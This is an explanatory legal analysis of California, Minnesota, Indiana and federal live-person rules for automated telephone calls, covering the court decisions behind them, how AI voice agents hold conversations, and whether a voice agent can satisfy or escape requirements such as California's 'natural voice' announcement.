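# Live-person requirements for automated calls when AI can sound human

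## What the live-person rule requires and how AI voice agents work

A live-person rule is a law that allows a machine to deliver a message by telephone only after a human has come on the line, introduced the call and asked for consent. California, Minnesota and Indiana have such rules. Legislators wrote them for equipment that dialed numbers and played recordings but could not answer a question or pass for an employee. A voice agent, an AI system that listens and replies in speech during a live call, can do both.

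### One call under the California rule

Suppose a Fresno roofing company uses a machine to call households it has never dealt with and play them a recorded offer. When a resident answers, California's *Public Utilities Code section 2874* requires a person to speak first, in an unrecorded, natural voice. Before the recording plays, that person must state the nature of the call and the company's name, address and telephone number, and ask whether the resident consents to hear the recording. The person must also tell the resident if AI generated the recorded voice. Once either side ends the call, the company must disconnect the machine from the line.

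Section 2874 requires the caller to "inquire" about consent but does not say what happens if the person refuses. Legislative staff have read it as requiring the caller to obtain consent. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2905* (2024), an analysis of a bill to amend the section, describes an announcement that must "obtain affirmative consent from the person being called." Section 2874 also does not define "natural voice" or "the person calling."

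California's *Public Utilities Code section 2873* permits calls from an automatic dialing-announcing device (ADAD) if the person called has already agreed to receive them from that caller. Otherwise, the caller must follow section 2874, which requires the announcement. *Public Utilities Code section 2871* defines an ADAD as automatic equipment that stores telephone numbers, or generates them at random or in sequence, and can deliver a prerecorded message to them. Section 2872, reproduced by FindLaw, exempts some other calls from these rules. For example, schools may use the devices to contact parents about attendance, and public agencies may use them for emergency warnings. A business may also send messages to established customers if its device does not dial at random or in sequence.

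The natural voice announcement requirement still applies mostly to cold calls. The resident in Fresno has never heard anyone from the roofing company speak, and so has no familiar voice to compare with the one on the line.

### Minnesota, Indiana and the other states

Minnesota's rule, enacted in 1987, allows the same two routes. *Minnesota's Automatic Dialing-Announcing Device Law* (2024), a memorandum for political campaigns from the state Attorney General's Office, sets out the statute in full. A caller may use an automatic dialing-announcing device only if the subscriber has requested or agreed to the message, or if a live operator obtains the subscriber's consent immediately before it plays. "Subscriber" includes other people in the household. "Message" means any call, whatever its content, so the rule applies to political candidates as well as businesses. The official 2025 edition of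 *Chapter 325E Trade Practices*, from the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, has the same text.

| Element | California, sections 2871 to 2874 | Minnesota, sections 325E.26 to 325E.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Stores or generates numbers and can deliver a prerecorded message | Selects and dials numbers and delivers a prerecorded or synthesized voice message |
| Route without a live introduction | Prior agreement between caller and person called | Subscriber has requested, consented to, permitted or authorized the message |
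| Who speaks first | "The person calling", in an unrecorded, natural voice | A live operator, immediately before the message |
| What the speaker must disclose | Nature of the call; name, address and telephone number of any organization represented | Name of the organization; purpose; goods or services promoted; any intention to solicit money |
| Consent | Speaker must ask whether the person consents to hear the recording | Operator must obtain consent before the message |
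| AI | Speaker must disclose an artificial voice in the recording | No equivalent duty |
| End of the call | Caller must disconnect the device when either side ends the call | Device must disconnect within ten seconds after the subscriber hangs up |
| Forbidden hours | 9 p.m. to 9 a.m. | Before 9 a.m. and after 9 p.m. |

The two states describe the first speaker differently. California's "natural voice" refers to how the speaker sounds, although the words "by the person calling" connect that voice to a person. Minnesota's "live operator" refers to the speaker's status, but the statute does not define the term. When the two laws were written, a caller could hardly meet one description without meeting the other, because anything that spoke naturally and answered questions was a live operator. A convincing AI voice agent can sound natural without being a person, so lawyers can argue over which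 words exclude it.

California's announcement includes an address and telephone number, which the resident could use afterwards to check on the caller. In Minnesota, the operator doesn't have to give either, but must disclose if the call will include a request for money.

Indiana's rule closely resembles Minnesota's. The Indiana Attorney General's Office lists five kinds of lawful prerecorded call, including messages played after a live operator obtains consent. According to the State of Indiana's *FAQs for Political Calls* (2016), a machine that selects and dials numbers is not an ADAD if it plays no recording and a live operator does the talking, so the restriction applies only to machines that speak.

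The Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee's *Automated Telephone Consumer Protection Act* (1991) reports that by October 1991, over 40 states had limited automated calling machines or otherwise restricted unsolicited telemarketing. That count includes every kind of restriction, so it does not show how many states required a live introduction. Legislators were worried about the scale of the calling. According to the committee's report, more than 180,000 solicitors used the machines to call more than 7 million Americans a day, and each machine could dial up to 1,000 numbers daily. Requiring a person to start every such call also limited how many calls a company could make, since an employee can hold only one conversation at a time.

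### California's 2025 amendment

California has revised its rule with AI in mind. CalMatters' *AB 2905* (2024), a record of the bill's passage, shows that it passed both houses without a vote against and that the governor signed it on September 20, 2024. Since January 1, 2025, the natural voice announcement has had to include a notice if the prerecorded message uses an artificial voice, which is the third item in the Fresno call. Section 2874 now defines an artificial voice as one "generated or significantly altered using artificial intelligence."

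An earlier draft of the bill, from March 2024, would have expanded the definition of the device to include equipment that can make a call using an artificial voice. In April, the California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *AB 2905* (2024) advised against this because the wider definition might catch lawful automated calls from businesses with a legitimate use for the technology. It recommended a disclosure duty in section 2874 instead. The legislature took that advice and enacted a notice requirement for recordings in place of the earlier text, which had covered AI-voiced calls as such.

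The Assembly's privacy committee acknowledged that the narrower bill would do little, calling its scope "quite narrow". In January 2024, calls using an AI imitation of President Biden urged between 5,000 and 20,000 New Hampshire residents not to vote in the state's primary. The committee's staff observed that a disclosure duty would not have prevented those calls, since the people responsible had shown minimal regard for existing voter suppression laws. The bill also did not cover scammers who talk with victims in real time, because ADADs by definition deliver prerecorded messages.

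Another problem is that the notice covers only the recording. A resident who hears that the coming message uses an AI voice doesn't learn whether the introducer speaking on the phone is human. The notice may even mislead, because a warning about an artificial voice implies that the speaker's own voice is not artificial. If the roofing company replaced its employee with a voice agent, the agent could accurately disclose that the recording uses an AI voice and leave the resident more confident than before that a human was on the line.

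This is circular because California added the notice in response to AI voices that people mistake for a person's, yet the notice is only as reliable as the listener's belief that a person is giving it. The agent's own speech would fit the new definition of "artificial voice" exactly, but the duty to disclose applies only to the prerecorded message. For the introduction, the section still uses the older term "natural voice", and the resident can judge only by ear whether the company has complied.

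### The federal rule

Under federal law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), which the U.S. Congress enacted as *Public Law 102-243* (1991), makes it unlawful to call protected lines with "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the called party's prior express consent, subject to exceptions such as emergencies. A caller who already has that consent does not need a live introduction. The Senate committee's report describes one way to get consent, in which a "live" caller asks whether the consumer will listen to a recorded or computerized message and switches to the machine after a yes. This was an example of how a telemarketer might comply, and the prohibition itself depends on consent. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which interprets the TCPA, confirmed that "artificial or prerecorded voice" covers current AI technologies that generate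 human voices. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2905* (2024) quotes the ruling, under which a caller needs prior express consent to initiate such a call unless an exemption or an emergency applies. Whether a company may use a voice agent under federal law therefore depends on what the resident agreed to before the call, while under the state rules it may depend on whether a live person spoke first.

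### How a voice agent holds a conversation

On each turn, a voice agent has to work out what the other person said, decide on an answer and speak it quickly enough that the person stays on the line. Developers build these agents in two main ways.

The older design is a chain of separate programs. Speech recognition turns the person's speech into text. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, reads the text and writes a reply. Speech synthesis turns the reply into sound. Quartz (2026) compares the arrangement to a relay. If each program waits for the one before it to finish, the delays add up. LiveKit, which supplies software for voice agents, says this usually causes 2 to 4 seconds of silence before each reply and makes conversation feel unnatural. On a cold call, a silence that long after "Who is this?" gives the resident time to hang up.

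Developers shorten the gap by running the stages at the same time, which is called streaming. The speech recognizer passes on fragments of the transcript while the person is still talking. The language model passes on its reply a few words at a time, and the synthesizer begins to speak before the reply is complete. According to LiveKit, this is now the standard design for agents in commercial use and can bring the total delay below one second. That is what a well-built system can achieve, not an average across real calls, and cheap or badly configured agents will be slower.

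The other design uses a single speech-to-speech model, which takes in audio and produces audio without a written stage in between. An earlier 2026 version of OpenAI's guide *Voice agents* recommended this design for conversations that need a fast first response, natural turn-taking and "barge-in", where the agent stops and listens when the person interrupts. It recommended the chain for businesses that want control over what the agent says, for instance in work that involves many approvals.

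A chained agent produces text at every step, so a company can keep a transcript, check a reply against its policies before the agent speaks it, and replace one component without changing the others. Chained agents also offer a wider choice of voices. Plivo, a telephone service provider, advises customers to use them when they need particular voice characteristics, including cloned voices. A company could therefore give its agent a real employee's voice, and if it kept the transcripts, an investigator might later find a written record of what the agent said.

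Neither design needs special telephone equipment, and the person at the other end needs only an ordinary telephone. In Plivo's instructions for a speech-to-speech agent, the telephone call reaches Plivo's service, passes over an internet connection to a software framework called Pipecat, and then goes to OpenAI's model. The instructions cover both inbound and outbound calls.

### Delay and interruption

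A voice agent has to handle the timing of a conversation as well as respond quickly. People pause mid-sentence, talk over each other and make small noises to show that they are still listening. Earlier voice systems handled this badly because they relied on a turn detector, a small program that judged whether the person had finished speaking. According to OpenAI's account of its own engineering, the much larger language model could start work only after the detector had decided that the person was finished, which made the exchange feel sluggish. Making the detector wait longer reduces interruptions but makes the agent seem slower.

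In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Live, a voice system that works without the detector. Its models are full-duplex, meaning they can listen while they speak. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* traces the term to telecom engineering, where it describes sound traveling in both directions at once. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, GPT-Live can murmur "mhmm" or "yeah" while the other person talks, and can stay quiet when that person needs a moment to think. For harder questions it uses a more capable model in the background while keeping the conversation going. It was first released to ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), dated September 10, announced that developers could use the same technology in their own applications and business workflows.

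These details matter to the live-person rule because delay and clumsy interruption are among the signs that a caller is a machine. A recording keeps talking when the resident says "Hold on," and a slow chain leaves three seconds of silence after a simple question. Developers now measure such faults so they can remove them. The current edition of OpenAI's *Voice agents* tells developers to record how long callers wait for an audible answer, and to compare both the median and the 95th percentile, the wait that only one reply in twenty exceeds. It also recommends tests for unwanted silence, for overlapping speech and for whether the agent stops talking when a person interrupts. Businesses have good reasons other than deception to want these improvements, since customers dislike slow service, but each one also removes a clue that a resident might have used to tell an agent from an employee.

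### The assumption behind the rule

An AI voice agent can easily deliver the introduction that section 2874 requires. If the roofing company used one in place of its employee, the agent would greet the resident, give the company's name, address and telephone number, and describe the offer. If the resident interrupted to ask how the company got the number, the agent would stop, answer, and return to the question of consent. Once the resident agreed, the agent would say that the recorded message uses an artificial voice, then start the recording. The resident would have heard everything the section requires a caller to say without speaking to a person.

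In 1991 the Senate committee wrote that automated calls "cannot interact with the customer except in preprogrammed ways." While that was true, a few seconds of ordinary conversation were good evidence that a person was on the line, so a legislature could require a live person without requiring proof of one. A live-person rule depends on a human-sounding voice being evidence of a human. If it no longer is, enforcers need other evidence that a person was on the call, or legislatures need another way to protect residents who answer the phone.

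## Identify what the live person was there to do

Callers have challenged live-person rules under the First Amendment because the rules restrict speech, and the judges who upheld them had to explain what a live person adds to a call. The California and Minnesota sections state no purpose, so the judges' reasons are the best available test of whether AI can replace that person. By that test, a voice agent can do much of what the operator did during the call, including hearing a refusal. But it removes the limit that paid human labor placed on the number of calls, and the Minnesota Supreme Court treated that limit as a main reason for the rule.

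### The reasons judges gave

In 1990 Larry Hall was running automatic dialing machines from a house in St. Paul. A Nevada company selling Las Vegas trips and a Texas company selling credit cards supplied the recordings. After complaints, some from a hospital's patients and staff, the state obtained a temporary injunction. Hall argued that the live-operator requirement violated the right to free speech. Justice Coyne's opinion in *State by Humphrey v. Casino Marketing* (1992) upheld the requirement.

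Minnesota's statute then covered only commercial calls, so Coyne applied the test that American courts use for advertising. Under that test, the state must have a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance that interest and fit it reasonably closely. Coyne accepted Minnesota's two stated interests, preventing fraud and protecting privacy at home, but found that requiring a live operator served only privacy. Recorded disclosures at the start of a call would deter fraud as well as live ones, and a skilled operator might persuade a resident to disregard them. Coyne doubted that the requirement would survive if preventing fraud were its only justification.

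On privacy, Coyne's opinion relies on two differences between machines and people. Machines reached an "astonishing number of households", and an operator would slow the calls down. Coyne held that this loss of efficiency in itself protected residents, because a ringing telephone demands an immediate response. Machines also could not tell who had answered. An operator could decide whether to go on with the call, but "machines cannot ascertain the propriety of proceeding with a message."

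Two years later the legislature extended the statute beyond commercial calls. Richard Van Bergen, a candidate for governor who had planned to use recorded calls, sued. In *Van Bergen v. Minnesota*, Judge Magill (1995), writing for the federal appeals court that covers the state, upheld the wider rule, mainly for a different reason. The court found recorded calls uniquely intrusive because of the machine's "inability to register a listener's response." A resident could hang up but could not tell the machine to stop calling, and so might have to answer the same unwanted caller repeatedly. A live operator would let the resident decline the message and ask the caller not to ring again, which would gradually reduce the number of calls.

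In *Bland v. Fessler* (1996), Judge Fletcher adopted that reasoning for California. The challenger, William Bland, used two machines to advertise a carpet-cleaning business. Fletcher reasoned that a salesperson at the door has a conversation with the householder, while a recorded call is a "one-way onslaught of information."

Judge Easterbrook (2017) connected the two lines of reasoning in *Patriotic Veterans, Inc. v. Zoeller*, a challenge to Indiana's rule. He wrote that the lack of a live person makes a call frustrating for the recipient and cheap for the caller, and that the low price multiplies the number of frustrating calls. This is true of recordings, but a good voice agent separates the two effects that Easterbrook could treat as one, because it makes the call less frustrating while keeping it cheap.

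### The dissent in Minnesota

Justice Tomljanovich accepted the limits on calling hours and the duty to disconnect, but dissented from Coyne's opinion on the live operator. Tomljanovich argued that the interruption has already happened once a resident picks up the telephone. After that, whether the caller is a person or a machine makes no difference to privacy, because the resident's remedy either way is to hang up. Most people can probably hang up more easily on a machine, so the requirement may make the intrusion worse. It also doesn't limit the number of calls, because a company willing to hire operators can make as many as before, and in Tomljanovich's view it "simply makes commercial speech more expensive."

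In the later Indiana case, Patriotic Veterans' *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2017) cites evidence that people are more comfortable hanging up on a recording than on a live operator. Patriotic Veterans is an advocacy group that wanted to make recorded calls, but the claim fits ordinary experience.

The argument about price is less convincing. A company will make fewer calls if each one costs more, and Coyne relied on this effect. The real disagreement is over whether a state may protect privacy by making a method of speech slower and more expensive. The majority held that it may, at least for advertising.

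A convincing voice agent is worse for the resident than either kind of call that Tomljanovich compared. The resident may feel as reluctant to hang up as they would with a person, while the company pays only what an automated call costs.

### Five functions

The opinions and the facts behind them suggest that a live person did five things. The table shows what happens to each if a company replaces the operator with a voice agent.

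| Function of the live person | Support in the decisions | Effect of using a voice agent instead |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting the number of calls | Central for Coyne; Easterbrook also links low cost to volume | Largely defeats it |
| Hearing a refusal | Central for Magill and Fletcher | Performs it, if the company records and obeys the answer |
| Judging whether to go on | Coyne | May perform it, depending on design and testing |
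| Making disclosures | Coyne thought a recording would do as well | Leaves it unchanged, apart from a new risk of persuasion |
| Giving someone to hold responsible | No judge relied on it; the facts of Hall's case suggest it | Leaves the company liable but removes a human witness |

### Limiting the number of calls

Hall claimed to place between 28,000 and 32,000 calls a day, and each machine could make up to 1,500, so Hall would have needed 20 machines to make 30,000 calls a day. If an operator had spent 20 seconds introducing each call, the introductions would have taken about 167 hours a day, or 21 eight-hour shifts. Hall also reported about 25 positive responses a day from each machine, or 500 from 20 machines. Operators would therefore have spent about 20 minutes on introductions for each positive response.

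This assumes that someone answers every call. Patriotic Veterans' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2017), which asked the US Supreme Court to review Easterbrook's decision, gives figures from the group's calls in other states. Recipients listened to the whole message on 20 to 30 percent of calls, and another 35 to 50 percent left it on voicemail or an answering machine. So people answered between 20 percent of calls, if nobody hung up early, and 65 percent, if someone picked up every call that didn't go to voicemail or an answering machine. The group called landlines on a chosen list, so this range is only a rough guide to other campaigns.

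The next table applies that range to Hall's 30,000 calls. The example prices are $20 an hour for an operator and 10 cents a minute for a voice agent. These are round figures, not market rates.

| Share of calls a person answers | Hours of introductions | Eight-hour shifts | Operators, at $20 an hour | Voice agents, at 10 cents a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 167 | 21 | $3,333 | $1,000 |
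| 65% | 108 | 14 | $2,167 | $650 |
| 50% | 83 | 11 | $1,667 | $500 |
| 20% | 33 | 5 | $667 | $200 |

On a day when people answer every call, the labor costs 167 times the hourly rate, and the voice agent costs 10,000 times its price per minute. At $20 an hour, an operator who speaks without a pause costs 33 cents a minute, so a voice agent is cheaper at any price below that. Operators also wait between calls, and the company pays for that time. If an operator spends half of each shift waiting, the break-even price doubles to 67 cents a minute.

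The share of calls answered changes the bill but not the ratio between the two columns. Even if people answer only 20 percent of the calls, the company needs five operators on the telephone every day, or no one if it uses AI agents.

Judges and callers have disagreed widely about how much the requirement costs. Magill called a live operator "only a marginally more costly option". Bland claimed that the requirement raised the cost of using a machine from under $2,000 to over $50,000, at least 25 times as much. Patriotic Veterans said live operators cost about eight times as much as automated calls.

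Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Magill had in mind an operator who announces the call, hears the answer and moves straight to the next person while the machine plays the message. Bland's message lasted 60 seconds. An operator who speaks for 20 seconds saves most of the labor of reading it all out, but adds a wage if the machine would otherwise run unattended. Fletcher records that Bland's two machines ran for twelve hours a day, enough for 1,440 one-minute calls. Introducing each call for 20 seconds would take one employee eight hours, a full working day.

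At a larger scale, finding enough operators matters more than their wages. According to David (2011), in *State v. Economic Freedom Fund*, a company called FreeEats used a system in Indiana that could call 1.7 million residents in seven hours. If everyone answered and heard a 20-second introduction, the company would need about 1,350 operators speaking nonstop for all seven hours. If one in five answered, it would still need 270. A company that uses voice agents can run more copies of the software instead of recruiting people, so staffing largely stops limiting how many calls it can make.

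Voicemail is an exception. Neither a human operator nor an AI voice agent can obtain consent from an answering machine, so neither may play the recording. By Patriotic Veterans' own figures, more than half of the messages it delivers in full are left on voicemail. A rule requiring consent during the call would stop those deliveries, and this protection would not depend on whether a human or an AI asked for consent.

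### Hearing a refusal

A voice agent can recognize "no", stop, and add the number to the company's do-not-call list, which Magill said a machine could not do. It may do this more reliably than a tired employee, since software can record every refusal in the same database before it ends the call.

The company decides whether its agent records a request for no more calls, which Minnesota's sections do not require. Magill assumed that an operator would pass such a request on and that the company would honor it. But a company can ignore a refusal that an employee hears, or configure an agent to treat "no" as an objection to overcome. To find out whether an agent passes refusals on, an enforcer should therefore check what the company does with the number after the call.

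A refusal also stops only the caller who receives it. Magill noted that a resident must respond once to each caller even when live operators make the calls. If voice agents make cold calling affordable for many more companies, a resident could successfully refuse every caller and still answer more calls than before.

Live callers also had to hear people's frustration, and an agent does not perform this part of the function. Fletcher quotes a complaint in the 1991 Senate report that automated calls do not let the caller "feel the frustration of the called party." An operator who hears angry people all day may slow down, complain to a manager or quit, and the company has to deal with the consequences. A voice agent can detect anger and record it, but nobody at the company has to listen to it.

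### Judging whether to go on

Coyne's examples show why the court wanted someone to exercise judgment. A machine would deliver its message to a child, an answering machine or a fax machine just as it would to an adult. According to a newspaper story Coyne cites, one machine had sold a *Playboy* subscription to a three-year-old. The Senate's list of problems, which Coyne reproduces, includes calls to emergency lines at hospitals and fire and police stations.

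A voice agent processes what the other person says, so it could apologize and end the call when it hears "This is the emergency room" or a voice that sounds like a small child's. But an agent that can follow an interruption may still fail to detect that it is talking to a child, and a developer has to decide what it should do when the signs are unclear. A company that relies on an agent to handle such calls should be able to show how it behaved in test calls with children, confused adults and hospital switchboards, and how human operators did with the same script.

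The comparison with humans matters because Coyne gave no evidence that operators use good judgment. An employee with a quota of consents has a reason to keep going when an elderly person sounds confused. Operators also couldn't solve every problem Coyne named. One was that machines call people who pay for an unlisted number, but an operator can't tell that a number is unlisted unless the person complains.

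Neither an operator nor an agent can exercise judgment until someone answers. A call to an emergency room has occupied the line by the time either can apologize. Only checking the number before dialing would prevent that, and the live-person rule does not require it.

### Making disclosures

On Coyne's reasoning, replacing the operator with a voice agent makes little difference here, because the agent can deliver the required introduction. Coyne's warning about skilled operators matters more, because an agent can argue with a resident who hesitates after the disclosures, as an employee could and a recording could not. A company that tests its agent's wording on thousands of calls may learn which answers keep hesitant people on the line.

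California's law gives disclosure more weight than Minnesota's did. Fletcher's decision upheld two California statutes, including a consumer protection provision that treated a recorded sales message without a natural-voice introduction as an unfair or deceptive practice. A California enforcer can therefore argue that the legislature cared about deception as well as privacy. If Minnesota defended its rule mainly as protection against deceptive AI, it would be relying on the interest that Coyne thought the operator did least to serve. It would need to show that listeners are harmed by mistakenly believing the speaker is human, and that spoken disclosures do not cure that harm.

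### Giving someone to hold responsible

None of the four opinions says that the live person was there to take responsibility, but Hall's case suggests why a legislature might want a live person for that purpose. An investigator from the attorney general's office tried several times to speak to Hall and failed. When the state ordered a deposition, Hall refused to appear without payment. The companies behind the recordings were in Nevada and Texas. Twenty operators in St. Paul would have known who had hired them and what script they had read.

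Minnesota's definition of a caller includes corporations and partnerships, so a company that replaces its staff with voice agents is still liable for the calls. But it no longer has employees who could testify about the calls or refuse to read a dishonest script. Recordings and transcripts may replace some of that testimony, though the company decides whether to keep them.

### What happens to the free-speech case

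The rule's legal defense rested partly on the machine's inability to listen. For speech other than advertising, a state may restrict the time, place or manner if the restriction does not depend on content, is narrowly tailored to a significant government interest, and leaves people other ways to communicate. Magill found a substantial interest because recorded calls intrude on homes and workplaces and because recipients have no chance to say the calls are unwelcome. A voice agent that records and obeys refusals removes the second reason.

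It also weakens a distinction in Fletcher's opinion. In *Martin v. Struthers* (1943), the US Supreme Court struck down a city's ban on door-to-door canvassing, partly because householders should decide for themselves whom to hear. Bland argued that recorded calls deserved the same protection. Fletcher disagreed because recorded calls were far more numerous, gave recipients no way to refuse future calls and involved no conversation. California also let residents choose to hear the recording, whereas the city had banned the visits outright. A voice agent holds a conversation and can offer a way to refuse future calls, so a company could now argue that its calls resemble visits to the door. The number of calls and residents' freedom to consent would still count against the company.

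Magill anticipated part of this in a footnote to the opinion. He considered recorded calls with an "automated consent option at the outset of the call", and answered that narrow tailoring does not require a state to choose the least restrictive method. That is still the law, but Fletcher also noted that a rule fails if it disregards means that are "far less restrictive and more precise". The automated consent option was only a suggestion in 1995, so a company that could show a court a working voice agent, and records that it honored every refusal, would have a stronger argument than Van Bergen did.

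The Indiana Supreme Court has already ruled on an early version of that argument. FreeEats called its product an artificially intelligent calling system. The system played recorded messages that responded to the listener, and the company's law firm, Venable (2010), said it could ask questions in a natural voice and record the answers. According to the Indiana Lawyer's *Justices hear 3 cases, including robo-calls appeal*, a lawyer told the justices that the company wanted to use the technology in place of a live operator and was not asking them to strike down the whole statute.

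In June 2010 the trial judge sided with FreeEats, ruling that Indiana could require consent but could not require the company to hire live operators to obtain it. The judge found that the automated system could get consent more quickly and that live operators would raise the company's costs more than tenfold. The Indiana Supreme Court reversed the ruling by four votes to one. Justice David wrote that a live operator lets people decline the message and ask for no further calls, and that the rule did not prevent FreeEats from using its system once it had consent. Under Indiana's constitution, a "purely economic burden" was not enough to invalidate the rule.

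The decision helps states but does not settle the question for modern voice agents. It concerned a preliminary injunction, and David discussed the First Amendment only briefly, after deciding that the claim was not properly before the court. He reasoned that the operator lets people refuse, but he did not explain why an automated system could not do the same, although the trial judge had found that the system in this case could obtain consent. Justice Sullivan, dissenting, would have held that the requirement violated both constitutions.

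### The reply that volume and interruption remain

A state has a good answer because every call still makes someone stop and pick up the telephone, and a machine that can hold a conversation can make just as many calls as one that plays a recording. Easterbrook described the harm as a loss of the recipient's time and mental energy, and a polite conversation may use more of both than a recording that the recipient cuts off after two seconds. If voice agents make cold calling cheaper, the state's interest in limiting it grows.

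A state also does not have to prevent every unwanted call to justify preventing some. A federal trial judge blocked the TCPA's limits on recorded calls to homes, partly because live callers made most unsolicited calls. The appeals court disagreed in 1995. The Los Angeles Times' *Ban on Auto-Dial Phone Ads Stands* reports that the court said Congress may reduce the number of intrusive calls without eliminating them all. Coyne had already answered the argument that live sales calls are just as intrusive in much the same way.

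Easterbrook upheld the Indiana law even though he assumed that live operators cost so much that it effectively banned recorded calls without advance consent. On that reasoning, a state can require advance consent even if live operators are not a practical alternative. A company that proved its voice agent could replace the operator perfectly would remove one justification for the rule, but the state could still require consent before the call.

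Recent challenges have mostly concerned the exceptions to live-person rules instead. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a law that singles out speech by topic must pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. Callers then argued that exceptions for schools, employers and existing customers made the rules depend on content. Easterbrook rejected this argument because Indiana's exceptions concern who may be called, not what the caller may say. In *Gresham v. Swanson* (August 2017), the Eighth Circuit reached the same result for Minnesota and treated Magill's opinion as binding.

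California's position is less certain. In *Gresham v. Picker* (2017), an unpublished decision, the Ninth Circuit left open whether Fletcher's opinion survives *Reed*. It refused to block the law because the challengers would still have been bound by the rest of it if the disputed exceptions were struck out. In *Victory Processing v. Fox* (2019), a case about Montana's robocall law, the court cited Fletcher's opinion in its account of earlier challenges to such laws. According to the Free Speech Center, Montana's law failed because it singled out five topics, including political campaigns. A legislature that revises a live-person rule for AI should therefore avoid limiting it to particular subjects.

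In these later decisions, the courts considered whether the rules treat speakers and subjects alike. They did not consider whether a machine that can hold a conversation still needs a human to introduce it. A state's best argument for requiring a human is that it limits the volume of calls, which works only if "live operator" means a human being. If a voice agent counts as a live operator, the rule no longer slows callers down. The state would then have to argue that people cannot refuse a machine, but that is the part of the reasoning that voice agents have weakened most.

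## Check whether the rule reaches an AI-voiced call

A court will ask whether a voice agent can be a "live operator" or have a "natural voice" only if the statute applies to the call. California's statute may not apply when an AI talks with the resident for the whole call, because it regulates machines that can play a prerecorded message. Minnesota's statute also covers synthesized voices, so it very probably applies. Federal law covers both AI voices and recordings, but it requires consent before the call, so a human introduction may not help the caller.

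### Four calls under three laws

Suppose the Fresno roofing company also sells in Minneapolis. Its system stores a list of mobile numbers and dials them automatically. Nobody on the list has dealt with the company or agreed to receive its calls. The table compares four ways of handling the call. In each, whoever speaks first makes every required disclosure, and the resident agrees to continue.

| Call | California | Minnesota | TCPA |
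|---|---|---|---|
| A human introduces a recording | Lawful | Lawful | **Uncertain.** The resident agrees during the call, but the FCC requires consent before it |
| An AI introduces a recording | **Uncertain,** probably unlawful. The AI's speech would have to be a "natural voice" and come from "the person calling" | **Uncertain,** probably unlawful. The introduction is itself a synthesized message with no live operator before it | Unlawful on the FCC's reading, which courts will probably share |
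| A human introduces an AI conversation | Lawful. If the rule applies, the introduction satisfies it | Lawful | **Uncertain,** for the same reason as a recording that a human introduces |
| An AI converses throughout | **Uncertain,** probably outside the rule | **Uncertain,** probably unlawful | Unlawful on the FCC's reading, which courts will probably share |

A caller must comply with both state and federal law, and none of the four calls is clearly lawful under both. The roofing company would be safer if an employee held the whole conversation, subject to the do-not-call rules, or if it got consent before calling.

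State law matters more for calls that federal law exempts. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) describes a 1992 FCC exemption for noncommercial calls made to residential landlines with an artificial or prerecorded voice. Callers must limit how often they call each line and offer a way to opt out. An advocacy group that calls landlines under those conditions does not need consent under federal law, so only state law could require a live person to speak first.

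### The gap in California

California's section 2871 covers only equipment that can deliver a prerecorded message, but a voice agent composes its replies during the call. If the agent never plays a recording, the company can argue that it is not using an automatic dialing-announcing device and that section 2874 therefore does not require an introduction.

Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read the definition the same way in their comment on real-time scams, and the same definition applies to lawful businesses.

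The drafting history supports that reading. According to CalMatters, AB 2905 began in February 2024 as a bill about electric companies' inspection reports. On March 21 its author, Assembly Member Low, replaced that text with the wider definition of the device, which would have included equipment able "to make a call using an artificial voice". Another member, Jim Patterson, had already proposed the same expansion in AB 2512. LegiPlex's *California Assembly Bill AB2512* (2024) shows no progress on that bill after its referral in late February, and Patterson later became a joint author of AB 2905.

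The Assembly's communications committee objected that the expansion could affect lawful robocalls that use artificial voices. But section 2871 already covered devices that play recordings in an AI voice, because those recordings are prerecorded messages. The new words would mainly have added equipment that speaks in an AI voice without playing a recording. On April 15, the committee persuaded the author to drop the new words, which removed the part of the bill that would have covered voice agents.

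Courts are often cautious about drawing conclusions from deleted text because legislators sometimes remove words they think are redundant. Here, however, the committee said the words would make the law too broad. Eight days later, the privacy committee's staff explained what the narrower bill would leave out. A company's lawyer could show a court both documents.

The March draft would have needed more work in any case, because it changed the definition of the device but not the announcement in section 2874. A person introducing an AI conversation would still have had to ask whether the resident consented to hear "the prerecorded message". A legislature that revives the idea should amend both sections.

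The FCC requires consent before a call that uses an AI voice, whereas section 2874 requires a notice during the call, and only about a recording. A company whose AI agent holds the whole conversation could therefore break the federal rule without triggering the state one. The Senate energy committee was only loosely correct in June 2024 when it called the bill's requirements "consistent with the FCC's ruling" on AI voices.

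### How an enforcer could argue that California's rule applies

Section 2871 refers to what the equipment can do, which may be more than it did on a particular call. Voice-agent software may also be able to play stored audio, such as a standard voicemail message. If the roofing company's system can, an enforcer could argue that it is an automatic dialing-announcing device even when the agent speaks live, and that the company may operate it only after a natural voice announcement.

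This argument would also cover smartphones, which store numbers and can play a recording to the person at the other end, but nobody thinks California requires a formal announcement before every call from a smartphone. Section 2874 also requires the caller to ask about "the prerecorded message", which makes little sense when there isn't one. A court would probably prefer the narrower reading, especially given the drafting history.

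The state would have a much better case if the company played any stored audio. A developer might record the disclosures once and have the agent play that file on every call, or leave the same recording whenever a call goes to voicemail. That audio is a prerecorded message in the ordinary sense, even if the AI improvises everything else. An enforcer should therefore ask the company for any sound files in its system and for logs showing when the system played them.

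If the gap exists, it gives companies a reason to automate more of the call. A company that plays a recording has to pay an employee to introduce it. If it replaces both with a voice agent, California's rule probably no longer applies. The consumer protection provision that Judge Fletcher upheld in 1996 does not close the gap, because it also concerns recorded messages.

### Whether AI speech can be a "natural voice"

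If an AI introduces a recording, the definition of the device no longer prevents the state from applying the rule. Section 2874 requires an unrecorded announcement, and a voice agent's speech is unrecorded because the software generates it during the call. The company would also have to show that the voice is "natural" and that the speaker is "the person calling".

The best argument against the company comes from the 2025 amendment, in which the California Legislature put "artificial voice" into the same section as "natural voice". Natural and artificial are opposites in ordinary English, so a voice that fits the definition of artificial should not also count as natural.

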